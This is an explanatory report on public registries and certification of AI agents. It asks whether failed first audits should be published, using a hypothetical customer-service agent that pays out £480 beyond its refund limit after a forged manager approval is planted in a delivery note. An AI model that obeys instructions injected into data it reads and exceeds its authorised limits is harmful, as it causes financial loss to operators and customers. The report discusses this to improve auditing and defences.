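# Public registries of certified AI agents and the case for publishing failed first audits

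## What is a public registry of certified AI agents, and who vouches for the agents on it?

A public registry of certified AI agents is a publicly searchable list of AI agents or the companies behind them. It shows which standard each one meets, who vouches for it, and until when. Buyers use these registries to vet suppliers. Most registries list only agents that passed a check or whose makers vouched for them. An agent that failed is either missing or added months later, after repairs, with no record of the failure. One proposal is to publish the result of every agent's first outside check, including failures.

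### Agents, and why a buyer cannot judge one by looking

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools such as email, code or payments. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a bare language model, which only produces text. In the paper's example, a customer-service agent reads a customer's question, searches the help pages, pulls the order history from the customer database and writes a reply. It can also issue a refund, change an order or pass the case to a person, often with nobody approving the steps in between. An agent's operator is the company or person that deploys it and is responsible for what it does.

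A demonstration shows a buyer that the agent handles ordinary questions well, but it is unlikely to cover the rare cases where serious faults occur, such as a customer hiding an instruction in a delivery note or an order history that belongs to somebody else. The agent may also behave differently once the operator changes the underlying model.

Buyers can learn little about an agent's safety from what companies publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected the public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. The researchers found no results from internal safety testing for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 240 safety fields they tried to fill, eight per agent, 135 stayed empty. The record was worst for platforms on which businesses build their own agents, where 69 of 104 fields were empty. An empty field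 means that the researchers found nothing public, so a buyer can't tell whether the company tested thoroughly without publishing the results or never tested at all.

Even the companies that jointly produce an agent on a business platform have only partial knowledge of it. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform cannot foresee every setting in which its customers will use the agent, and that the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Documents about the model alone can therefore give false reassurance about the agent. A useful check has to specify the exact agent, model version, tools and data flows it covers.

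### Four things called registries

People in this field use the word "registry" for at least four different things.

A directory helps people and software find agents and tools. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has an official one. Under the protocol's *Moderation policy*, the maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and tools that do not run, but they leave up buggy tools and tools with known security holes. A listing there is evidence of little more than the tool's existence.

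An identity registry lets one party confirm which agent it is dealing with. The Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft specification that ties an agent to a web domain and a cryptographic key, and states its limits: "ANS establishes identity. Applications still decide what a peer may do." A registry can also hold compliance information alongside identity. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five systems, including the NANDA Index, where an agent's record can carry audit results as digitally signed statements. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the audit was any good.

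Companies also keep inventories of the agents running on their own premises. Microsoft's *Agent registry convergence* describes one where administrators with the right permissions can see every agent in their organisation, whoever made it, and outsiders cannot see any.

The fourth kind, the public compliance registry, is the one that matters for certification. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* describes one example, the STAR Registry. The Alliance, an industry body for cloud and AI security, uses the registry to publish each organisation's listing, level of assurance, badges and submitted documents.

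Governments also keep registers. The EU's register of AI systems records that a system exists and who provides it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that registration does not control what the system does once it is running, and that the register omits every agent outside Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Those agents are probably the majority. They normally include customer-service agents, which Nannini and colleagues class as high-risk only if they feed into decisions about credit or insurance.

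### The ladder of assurance, and who pays

*Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, breaks any compliance scheme into four questions: how should the thing perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what about next week? Registries differ most visibly on who says so. NIST distinguishes a first party, usually the supplier, from a second party, usually the purchaser, and a third party independent of both. A purchaser can run its own tests, but every other purchaser then has to repeat them. Public registries rely mainly on the word of suppliers and independent bodies, with roughly three levels of assurance ranging from one to the other.

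Self-certification is the lowest level, where the operator declares that its agent meets a standard and nobody outside checks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes how this works in the AI branch of the STAR scheme. The operator fills in a questionnaire on how its service implements the Alliance's list of security controls, and the answers go on the registry. This mainly takes the operator's own staff time.

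At the next level, someone other than the operator reviews the self-assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance does this with an AI service called Valid-AI-ted, which scores the questionnaire. The Alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry* gives the price as $595, or nothing for corporate members. The fee covers up to ten scoring attempts within a year and a badge for a submission that passes. An operator that passes on its ninth attempt earns the same badge as one that passes on its first. The service scores only the operator's own account and doesn't examine the agent, so a complete, well-written but false answer could pass.

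The highest level is third-party certification, in which an outside body states that it has checked the agent and found that it meets the standard. An auditor gathers the evidence and a certifier decides whether to issue the certificate, though one organisation may do both. An accreditation body may also attest that these organisations are competent to do this work, according to the definition in the Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing* directs operators seeking the upper level of its STAR scheme to an accredited certification body or assessment firm. The operator pays that body or firm for the audit, then pays the Alliance a certificate fee that ranges from €600 for a company of up to ten people to €12,000 for one with more than 1,500. The Alliance also lets operators display certificates from elsewhere,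 such as AIUC-1, a third-party standard for the safety, security and reliability of AI systems.

So the operator, who has the most to lose from a bad result, pays at every level. The buyer relies on the result but pays nothing towards it directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about audits of the leading AI developers. It calls for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and for urgent work on other ways of paying. For agents, certification shopping means applying to several certifiers, or repeatedly to one, and showing only the success.

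Third-party certificates also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on the company's word, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Some certificates concern the operator more than the agent. One route to the upper STAR level builds on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Alliance says certification to that standard shows that a management system exists, but a company with excellent procedures can still have an agent that refunds the wrong customer. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and described the quality of what they sell as unclear.

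### One agent, from application to listing

Suppose a company called Fellgate runs a customer-service agent for small online shops. The agent answers questions, looks up orders and may refund up to £100 without asking anyone. In January Fellgate self-certifies, declaring among other things that the agent never exceeds its refund limit without a person's approval. The declaration goes on a public registry.

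In March a large customer asks for something stronger, so Fellgate applies to a certifier. The scope they agree on covers version 3 of the agent, the model it runs on, and its connections to the order database, the payment system and email. The first audit takes place in April. A first audit is an agent's first outside check against the standard, before any repairs that result from it. The auditor runs 200 test conversations. In a dozen of them, a tester has typed a fake manager's approval into the order's delivery note, and the agent pays out £480.

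The certifier refuses the certificate in May and sends Fellgate a report. Fellgate's engineers had written the refund limit into the model's instructions, where a cleverly worded message could get the model to ignore it. They move the limit into the payment system, which now rejects any larger refund that lacks a staff code. (Nannini and colleagues also identify how to restrict an agent's powers from outside the model as a central security problem for agents.) A second audit in June finds no faults, and in July the certificate appears on the registry, valid for a year.

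| Event | Who learns of it | Does a reader of the registry normally see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification, January | Everyone | Yes |
| Application, March | Fellgate and the certifier | No |
| First audit, April | Fellgate, the auditor and the certifier | No |
| Failure, May | Fellgate, the auditor and the certifier | No |
| Repair, May to June | Fellgate and the auditor | No |
| Second audit, June | Fellgate, the auditor and the certifier | Only through the certificate that follows |
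| Listing, July | Everyone | Yes |

The pattern follows the STAR scheme, in which the Cloud Security Alliance publishes a listing once the operator has met the requirements. In the reviewed self-assessment, too, an applicant who fails gets private feedback on each control and may revise and resubmit, as the Alliance explained when it launched the service.

Fellgate's entry should concern a buyer for two reasons. It would be identical to the entry of a competitor whose agent passed its first audit. The January declaration also stayed on the registry between the April audit and the June repair, even though an auditor had shown that part of it was false. Nothing in the story required Fellgate to take it down.

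Registries omit failed audits partly because of how the field defines its terms. NIST's glossary entry *Conformity Assessment* uses the international definition of checking against a standard, "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", and a note adds that the outcome can be negative. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, quotes a definition of certification in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that has no such note. It defines certification as an independent body's statement that a system has "successfully met" criteria set in advance. A failed audit therefore produces no certificate for a registry of certificates to list. To publish failures, registry operators would have to start listing audits.

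The opposite error, a false pass, also leaves no trace. If the auditor had not thought of the delivery note, Fellgate would have received a certificate in April for an agent that did not meet the standard.

### What publication is supposed to improve

Suppose Fellgate's entry also listed a failed first audit in April, over the refund limit, followed by a repair and a pass in June. The scheme might publish the failure at once, or only after a cure period, a fixed time in which the operator may repair the fault. Whether this would give readers better grounds for trust depends on which of three things they are being asked to trust.

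The first is Fellgate's agent, which paid out £480 because of a forged note. A reader may think less of the agent for this, or more of it because someone found and fixed the flaw.

A certifier that publicly rejects some applicants gives some evidence that its approval is hard to get. The UK government reports that the public cares as much about who does the assuring as about how they do it, so a certifier's record of refusals could matter a lot. Fellgate's failure might hurt Fellgate while helping every other holder of the same certificate.

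Self-certification as a practice is the hardest case. Fellgate vouched for its agent in January and was wrong. Imagine that 100 self-certified agents go through first audits and the registry publishes all the results. If five fail, readers have reason to take the next self-certification fairly seriously. If 60 fail, they should trust it much less. Publication is useful in both cases, because the aim is warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy something is. Publication could also change the failure rate. Operators who expect a public failure may test harder before they certify their agents, or they may never ask for an audit. If they avoid audits, the 100 would include only operators confident enough to apply, and their failure rate would be a poor guide to the rest.

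## How do existing agent registries work, and what does an entry show?

An operator can keep a failed audit private only if it controls what the registry publishes, and existing registries differ widely in how much control they give operators. Operators submit their own entries to the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry and to the BASIS Directory, a list of self-certified agents. The security company SecureAuth chooses and scores the agents in its registry. Under ERC-8004, a specification for registries on a blockchain, an operator decides whether to request a check and who should do it, but can't delete the result. The EU's database of high-risk AI systems will hold the information that companies are legally required to file.

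### The STAR Registry

The STAR Registry began with cloud services. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* reports more than 3,400 assessments in the cloud programme and invites providers of AI models, platforms and applications to add theirs.

Intercom's entry is a useful one to read closely, because Intercom sells a customer-service agent that does much the same job as the one in the Fellgate example. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Intercom, Inc*, which goes back to 2016, contained these items in August 2026:

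| Item | Date shown | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Place on the registry | Since 6 July 2016 | Nobody; this is only a date |
| Questionnaire on cloud security (STAR Level 1) | 1 July 2026 | Intercom |
| Questionnaire on AI security (STAR for AI Level 1) | 21 July 2026 | Intercom |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for managing AI | 5 July 2026 | An outside certifier, whose name the entry omits |
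| AIUC-1 certificate for an AI system or product | 11 January 2026 | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which runs AIUC-1 |

The questionnaires contain Intercom's own answers to mostly yes-or-no questions, and buyers can read them on the registry. The certificates are harder to use because neither certificate's line in the entry gives the agent, model version or tools covered, the auditor's name, the findings or an expiry date.

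The lack of scope in registry entries is a particular problem for AIUC-1, which certifies one specific system or product. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser notes that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. A company that sells three agents could certify only one, and its entry would look the same as if it had certified all three.

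The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced on 30 June that organisations already on the registry could add the AIUC-1 mark to their listings. The Alliance doesn't check the agents itself, but it is one of the standard's technical contributors, so it isn't fully independent.

In practice, a company doesn't seem to need any STAR assessment other than AIUC-1. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026), which covers an automation company, shows only AIUC-1. So does its *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), which covers a company that sells AI coaching for sales staff. Alpharun's "listed since" date is 21 July 2025, eleven months before the Alliance announced the designation, so it is probably the certificate's date rather than the date the listing began.

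An operator can put its questionnaire on the registry without scoring or have Valid-AI-ted score it first. Cloud Security Alliance members can have it scored as often as they like, and non-members up to ten times. Only the operator receives a low score, and the listing does not show it.

A buyer therefore learns very little from a missing badge, since the operator may have failed four times or never asked for a score. An operator that keeps failing could presumably also use the direct route to publish the same answers without a badge.

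The Cloud Security Alliance has considered showing more. Its *Valid-AI-ted* predicted that buyers would soon filter listings by score, which would let them tell a bare pass from a very good one, though they still would not see the attempts before the pass. In November 2026 the text of the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk*, another customer-service software company, showed that a self-assessment had passed the scoring but did not give the score.

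Zendesk also holds STAR for AI Level 2, the audited level. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named it and Microsoft as the first two organisations to reach that level, in November 2025. At launch, Level 2 required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside body and a self-assessment that had passed Valid-AI-ted. It did not require an auditor to check the company against the Alliance's own list of AI controls.

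The Alliance has since opened routes through ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, and SOC 2, a common American form of audit report on a service company's controls. It now tells applicants to have the certifier or auditor extend the check to cover that list, which is an improvement. Zendesk's entry still uses the wording from the launch and gives no auditor's name or findings.

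If a self-assessment goes more than a year without an update, the Alliance labels it "Deprecated" but keeps it on the registry. In November 2026, the Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Renewtrak Renewals Management System* (2024) still displayed a self-assessment from January 2024 with that label. In a note on the listing, the Alliance says that deprecated assessments "do not necessarily indicate non-compliance" and advises readers to contact the company.

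That is fair to a company that forgot the paperwork, but the same label covers a company that can no longer meet the standard. Some of these leftover entries are useless. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Customer Solution* (2020) is still up nearly six years later, and its text identifies neither a company nor a product.

A lapse can also become hard to see once the company renews. In October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Assurance* (2022), which covers a software-packaging service, had not been updated since April 2022. A year later, the Alliance showed the service as listed since April 2022 and renewed in March 2026. Anyone who saw only those two dates would assume that the company had kept its assessment current throughout.

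Outside certificates appear to follow different rules. The AIUC-1 line in Alpharun's entry had no "Deprecated" label in August 2026, more than a year after the only date it showed, although AIUC-1 requires an annual review. Alpharun may well have passed that review on time, but the entry doesn't show whether it did.

### The BASIS Directory

Vorion, which maintains the BASIS standard for AI agents, labels its *BASIS Directory* "Self-certified · not audited" and adds "No audit. No endorsement. No warranty." The directory is meant for developers, including open-source projects, who want people to find their software without paying for a certificate.

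Vorion's *BASIS conformance* describes a process in which the developer does all the checking. The developer downloads a test suite that covers 16 factors in five groups, runs it and gets a report of the factors that passed. The developer then posts the report online and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

Vorion's *Submit a manifest* calls a registry entry a manifest. The manifest lists the agent's name and version, the publisher and its web domain, the version of the standard, the factors the agent implements, and the address and hash of the test report. The developer signs the manifest with a cryptographic key and emails it to Vorion for publication.

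In some ways this is better evidence than the Intercom entry. It names a version of the agent and points to a test result, and if the code is open, a sceptical reader can rerun the same test suite. Readers can also spot a partial shortfall by checking which of the 16 factors an agent covers.

The cryptography doesn't stop developers from choosing which reports to publish. A developer who fails the suite eight times and passes on the ninth can post only the ninth report, and its hash will still be valid.

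Developers who want an outside check can go to AgentAnchor, the certification authority for the standard. Its certificate also makes an agent eligible for commercial listing on Aurais, a separate site for pre-certified agents. The free directory's front page gives no expiry date for entries and no rule for recording AgentAnchor's refusals there. If no such rule exists, a developer could fail the audit and keep the self-certified listing, much as Fellgate's January declaration remained in place after its April audit.

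### SecureAuth's Agent Trust Registry

SecureAuth (2026), which sells software for controlling who can log in to what, opened its registry to the public on 29 April. The company selects widely used business agents and evaluates them against its own security framework. Operators cannot choose whether their agents appear. Each entry has a trust score, an assessment of the agent's identity controls, information on governance, and recommendations for deploying the agent safely.

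This removes one kind of selection. The maker of a weak but popular agent can't stay out by declining to apply, and a poor result can become public without the maker's consent.

The meaning of a poor result is less clear, because the announcement doesn't explain the scale, the pass mark (if there is one) or the evidence behind a score. An outsider also normally sees less than an auditor with access from the operator. If SecureAuth relies on public documents, it will find the same gaps that Staufer and colleagues found.

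SecureAuth also has a commercial interest in the results. It built the registry on Agentic Authority, its own product for monitoring and restricting agents, and a buyer worried by an agent's entry is a likely customer for that product. SecureAuth therefore has an incentive to exaggerate risk, whereas a certifier paid by the operator is under pressure to be lenient. That doesn't make SecureAuth's scores wrong, but it is a reason to want the method made public. The company calls the registry "vendor-neutral", which overstates its independence.

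SecureAuth says it updates the registry regularly but doesn't explain how entries end. A first score would survive an update only if the registry kept old scores, and SecureAuth mentions no score history in its announcement.

### ERC-8004: failures on a blockchain

ERC-8004 is a specification for recording agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. A blockchain is a shared ledger copied across many computers, so no single party can quietly rewrite it. As of May 2026, the specification described three linked registries: one for identities, one for customer feedback and one for validation (checks by someone other than the operator).

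Anybody can register an agent. The owner receives a digital token that represents the agent, and can sell that token like any other. The entry links to a file with the agent's name, a description, the addresses at which people or software can reach it, and, optionally, the methods it supports for establishing trust.

To request a check in the validation registry, the agent's owner or operator files a request that names a validator and points to the material to check, including the inputs and outputs of the work. Only that validator can respond. The response is a number from 0 to 100, where 0 can stand for a fail and 100 for a pass, and it may come with a link to evidence. Requests are public, so readers can also see those the validator has not answered. None of the other four registries shows unanswered requests.

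Under the specification, hashes and pointers on the blockchain can't be deleted, so a failure is as permanent as a pass, though not always as visible. Suppose Fellgate had requested its April audit this way and received a 0, then filed a new request in June and received 100. The registry's summary function would report two validations with an average score of 50.

But a validator may answer the same request again, and the registry's record holds only the latest answer. If the validator replaced April's 0 with a 100 in June, the summary would show one validation with an average of 100. A programmer could still find the 0 in the blockchain's log of past events, but an ordinary buyer wouldn't think to look there.

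An operator can more easily avoid even that by commissioning a private check first and filing the request only when it expects to pass. It can also register the same agent again under a new number and abandon the old entry. Or it can pick a friendly validator, because the specification sets no qualifications for validators and leaves others to set their incentives. Readers can restrict the summary to validators they trust, but they need to know which ones deserve that trust. Accreditation bodies make that judgment for conventional certificates.

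The registry is designed mainly to check an agent's work, so a score of 100 may mean that the agent did one job correctly. That would not show that the agent meets a safety standard.

#### The Sentinel8004 scan

The feedback registry has already had problems. Sentinel8004's *We scored every agent. Most failed* reports a scan of all 2,902 agents registered on Celo, one of the blockchains with ERC-8004 registries. The software reads each registration, tests whether the agent's addresses respond, and combines five layers of scoring into a number from 0 to 100. It labels agents trusted if they score 70 or more and flags those that score below 30.

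The faults Sentinel8004 describes include clones that one owner registered in bulk, addresses that lead nowhere, and entries with placeholder names and no description. "Failed" is a strong word for some of these. Sentinel8004 describes no test of whether a working agent stays within its limits, so its failures differ from failed audits.

More seriously, Sentinel8004 reports that 1,797 fake wallets, or blockchain accounts, had left customer feedback that inflated the reputations of three agents. (Its counts for the three agents, 936, 437 and 431, add up to 1,804.) Each wallet had made exactly two transactions, one to receive money and one to leave feedback. The blockchain's own summary function gave an agent called Loopuman a score of 98. Sentinel8004 gave it 35, which still counts as "fair" on its scale.

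Sentinel8004 now ignores feedback from wallets with fewer than five transactions. Its test covered only two honest agents and the three groups of fake wallets that had prompted the rule. An attacker could get around the rule by making three more transactions from each wallet. The rule also discards feedback from real customers who are new to the network.

The ERC-8004 specification already warns that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation, and it leaves the filtering to outside services such as Sentinel8004. Because nobody can edit the ledger, false praise stays on it permanently, as do records of genuine failures. The attack used customer feedback and did not affect validation scores, but validation has a similar weakness, since nothing in the specification stops an operator from naming a validator that it secretly controls.

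Sentinel8004 also writes its own scores to the blockchain, so an operator on Celo can get a permanent bad score without asking for a check. This is closer to SecureAuth's model than to the validation registry's.

### The EU database and Article 45

The EU's register is the only one of the five that companies must join. Article 71 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set up a database of high-risk AI systems, and Article 49 requires providers to register systems listed in Annex III before putting them on the market. Under the Act, a provider is roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

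Most agents like Fellgate's will stay outside the database, as the first section explained. An agent that screens CVs and ranks applicants is a better example, because Nannini and colleagues class it as high-risk under Annex III. They also note that the Act does not define "agent". The database will list "AI systems", and none of the fields set out in Annex VIII marks a system as an agent.

Those fields go well beyond what the STAR Registry showed for Intercom. The provider must give:

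- its name and contact details, and the system's trade name
- the intended purpose, with a short description of the data the system uses and how it works
- the system's status: on the market or in service, no longer so, or recalled
- the EU countries where it is available
- a copy of the provider's declaration that the system complies, and instructions for use
- for any outside certificate, its number, its expiry date, a scanned copy and the name of the body that issued it

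The public will be able to search most entries, but those on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only authorities can see.

The last group of fields will usually be empty for agents. Under Article 43, a provider needs an outside check mainly for certain biometric systems, such as some forms of face recognition. For the other uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system and signs the declaration. So the database will largely record self-certifications, though these are compulsory and providers can be fined for breaking the underlying rules.

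Any outside check is done by a "notified body", a certifier designated by a member state. Certificates for Annex III systems last at most four years, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw them earlier. Under Article 45, a notified body must tell the national authority that oversees it, and the other notified bodies, about certificates it has refused, suspended or withdrawn. It must tell the other bodies about issued certificates only on request. Annex VII requires applicants to declare in writing that they haven't lodged the same application with another body.

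Together these rules make certification shopping much harder, because if one certifier turns a company down, the next one should know before the company applies. EU lawmakers evidently considered refusals useful information, and in this one respect gave them priority over passes.

Buyers don't get that information. Article 45 binds the notified bodies to confidentiality, and Annex VIII has no field for a refusal. A buyer benefits only indirectly, because a company that one body has refused will find it harder to get a certificate from another. A recall would appear in the status field, but only after the system has reached the market. Because most high-risk agents never go to a notified body, publishing the information shared under Article 45 would reveal little about them.

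Registration has also been delayed. The AI Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, including registration. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission published in November 2025, moves the start for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Does any of them name agents that fail a first audit?

None of these five registries routinely names agents that failed a first audit. ERC-8004 could hold such a record, but only if the operator publicly requested the first check. SecureAuth can publish a low score, though it doesn't present its evaluations as certification audits. A failure appears in the STAR Registry only as a missing badge, if at all.

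ClawSecure, a scanning service, may come closer to publishing failed first audits. It checks agents in the ecosystem around OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for ClawSecure Security Platform* (2026) describes a registry of more than 2,890 audited agents, with public reports for all scan results. If that is accurate, the registry shows bad results as well as good ones. However, these are automated scans that ClawSecure repeats whenever an agent's code changes, and it is unclear from the listing whether the first report stays public after the second. ClawSecure also supplied the description itself, and its STAR entry is based on a self-assessment.

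| Registry | Who may list | Who checks | Main fields | How an entry ends | Can a failure appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR Registry | Providers of cloud and AI services | The provider, scoring software or an outside auditor, depending on the level | Company, type of assessment, date, badges, submitted documents | Self-assessments get a "Deprecated" label after a year without an update, and can stay up for years | No; low scores stay private |
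| BASIS Directory | Developers who have run the BASIS tests | The developer | Agent, version, publisher, factors covered, link to test report | Front page gives no expiry rule | Only as missing factors in a report that the developer chose to post |
| SecureAuth's registry | SecureAuth selects the agents | SecureAuth | Trust score, identity, governance, deployment advice | SecureAuth updates entries; it has announced no expiry rule | Yes, as a low score, on a scale that the announcement doesn't explain |
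| ERC-8004 validation registry | Anybody who registers an agent | A validator that the operator names | Validator, score from 0 to 100, date of last update, optional tag | Records are permanent, but a later answer can replace the score on display | Yes, if the operator requests the check |
| EU database | Providers of high-risk systems, by legal duty | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometric systems | Provider, purpose, status, declaration, any certificate and its expiry date | Provider changes the status; certificates last up to four years | A recall can; a refused certificate can't |

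## What does an agent have to do to pass?

The STAR Registry lists certificates from other bodies, and its entries include very little about how an agent earned them. The best-documented certificate made specifically for agents is AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). To get it, an operator has to meet the requirements that apply to its agent, fix any gaps, let AIUC attack the agent in thousands of simulated conversations, and go through an outside audit. The published standard doesn't include the score an agent needs in the simulations. If the agent falls short, the operator normally fixes it and tries again, and the public sees only the certificate.

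### The requirements

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The version of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six groups: 8 on data and privacy, 10 on security, 12 on safety, 4 on reliability, 15 on accountability and 2 on harm to society. The full text accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The requirements break down into 130 specific measures, called controls, as Limebear explains in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice AI company ElevenLabs. Sixty-five of the controls are mandatory.

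Most of the requirements concern what the operator has in place, such as a written plan for security breaches, a record of where it processes data and a documented check on its model supplier. Only six call for third-party tests of the agent itself. Those tests, due at least every three months, cover deliberate attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, risks that customers have defined, invented facts and misuse of tools.

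Fellgate's agent, which paid out refunds on a forged approval, would have had trouble meeting requirement D003, which covers unsafe tool calls. The controls under D003 include restricting the agent to approved tools, capping its transactions and logging its actions. In its submission, AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as an example and describes human approval for sensitive actions as optional.

Some other requirements have weaker evidence behind them. For the two on harm to society, which cover cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results. Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society groups, and he advises buyers to look up which tests were used for them.

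### From application to certificate

Suppose Fellgate had applied for AIUC-1 in March. The process would have gone roughly like this:

1. Scoping: Fellgate picks the product it wants to certify, and AIUC works out what the agent can do and what could go wrong.
2. Gap assessment: AIUC's team compares Fellgate's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard.
3. Repair: the same team helps Fellgate fill the gaps.
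4. Adversarial testing: AIUC designs a set of tests for this agent, runs them and grades the results.
5. Audit: an accredited firm of Fellgate's choice examines the evidence and writes a report.
6. Certificate: AIUC reviews the report and the test results, then issues a certificate that lasts 12 months.
7. Upkeep: AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, and an auditor checks the controls again after a year.

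Steps 2 and 3 divide the work as described in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, by the accounting firm Sensiba, describes a larger role for the auditor, who collects the evidence and makes sure the company closes any gaps before testing starts. Sensiba announced its own full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026).

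In *The Trust Gap in AI*, an episode of the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and his colleague David Meyer said that the formal process takes about eight weeks, with the first four for testing. Companies often need six months to prepare beforehand. Meyer added that applicants have typically already invested heavily in AI security. The agents AIUC tests are therefore probably better than average, and their failure rate would understate the rate among agents in general.

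Meyer also described how AIUC tests whether an agent will use offensive language. It sends the agent prompts meant to provoke such language and grades the replies. The assessors then look at the code to see which filters the company built to prevent offensive replies. They need both kinds of evidence because a filter may not work, and an agent without one may behave well in a short test by luck.

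### Where a first failure goes

In Fellgate's case, AIUC would probably discover the forged-approval problem in step 4. Fellgate would move the refund limit into the payment system, and AIUC would test the agent again. The auditor would then find a working limit, and the certificate would follow as usual.

Companies are meant to repair the vulnerabilities that testing finds before their agents are certified. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide on the website of Intercom's customer-service agent, gives the outcome of the testing stage as "Evaluation vulnerabilities are identified and mitigated". Sensiba also expects repairs to come before certification. This arrangement has substantial benefits. A customer is better off with a repaired agent than with a correct record of a broken one, and engineers can be more open with a tester who isn't about to publish the results.

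AIUC-1 has at least three stages that could count as the "first audit", which complicates the proposal to publish first-audit results. The final audit is called an audit, but it comes after the operator has fixed everything that AIUC's tests found, so a registry that published only final-audit failures would list very few. The gap assessment comes first, but it mostly checks for missing policies and safeguards, and publishing it would penalise companies for asking what they still had to do. The first round of adversarial tests is probably the best choice, because that's when an outsider first measures how the agent behaves.

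Some failures happen even earlier. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* advises operators to test continuously so that they "fail privately" and have time to make repairs before the official test. Mindgard sells that kind of testing, but the advice is sensible. An operator that follows it will find many of its agent's faults before AIUC does, and AIUC and the auditor may never learn of them.

Operators can also fail after they have the certificate. According to Mindgard, a failed quarterly test puts the certificate at risk, but AIUC has published no procedure for repairs or grace periods. A buyer therefore can't tell whether an operator that fails loses its certificate immediately, gets time to fix the fault, or keeps the certificate until the next test.

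### What the private report tells a buyer

The certificate comes with an audit report, which is 100 pages long according to the description of a podcast episode called *AIUC-1*. Buyers have to ask the vendor for it. Fin recommends doing so and looking for the product covered, the version of the standard, the technical test results, the evidence for each control and the arrangements for further testing.

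A buyer could learn far more from Fellgate's report than from a registry entry, including that the certificate covers version 3 of the agent, that AIUC tested the refund tool, and how often attacks on the agent succeeded. Limebear writes that the standard produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk.

However, neither Fin nor Limebear says whether those rates come from the first round of tests or the last one after repairs. If Fellgate's report gives only the June results, the buyer sees a perfect score on refund limits and doesn't learn that the agent failed in April. Including the April results as well would let the buyer see what went wrong and how Fellgate dealt with it. In its refund example, AIUC has the report record "findings, remediation and retest, residual risk", which suggests that a good report would give both sets of results. A buyer should ask specifically for the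 first-round figures, along with the results of the latest quarterly test.

Limebear also lists what a company receives at the end of the process. The certificate and the badge come "upon passing", but the list doesn't set that condition for the audit report. If companies that fail also get a report, then the document a registry would need to publish a failure already exists, but only the operator, the auditor and AIUC have it.

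Insurers can see more of the certification data than the public can. Dattani told Security & GRC Decoded that insurers pay AIUC a fee for the data when a certified company takes out a policy, so those with money at stake evidently don't rely on the badge alone.

### What could count as a pass

Conventional software usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input. An agent may refuse a forged approval on Monday and accept it on Tuesday, even if nobody has changed anything. Dattani says this is why AIUC runs its tests thousands of times. With thousands of results, somebody has to decide how many failures are too many.

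The published standard doesn't settle what an agent has to do to pass. Requirement D004 requires the operator to have experts evaluate the agent's tool calls at least every three months, and its controls cover choosing assessors, testing regularly, and documenting results and repairs. Read literally, D004 allows an operator to comply whatever the results are. D003 requires safeguards to prevent unauthorised actions but doesn't give a tolerable failure rate. The description of *AIUC-1* states that "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't", which suggests a clear threshold. AIUC may well have one, but outsiders don't know what it is.

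A certifier could set the passing standard in several ways, and the choice can determine whether an agent passes. In Fellgate's first audit, the agent failed 12 of 200 test conversations. Suppose that 40 of the 200 were about refunds and that all 12 failures were among those 40.

| Rule | Fellgate's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An average of at least 90% | 188 of 200, or 94% | Pass |
| At least 90% in every category | 28 of 40 on refunds, or 70% | Fail |
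| No critical failures | 12 unauthorised payments | Fail |

The average is the worst of these rules for a safety test, because good results on easy questions make up for bad results on dangerous ones. The average also depends on the mix of questions. If the auditor had added 800 routine questions about delivery times and the agent had answered them all correctly, the average would have risen to 98.8%, even though the agent would still have paid out on all 12 forged notes.

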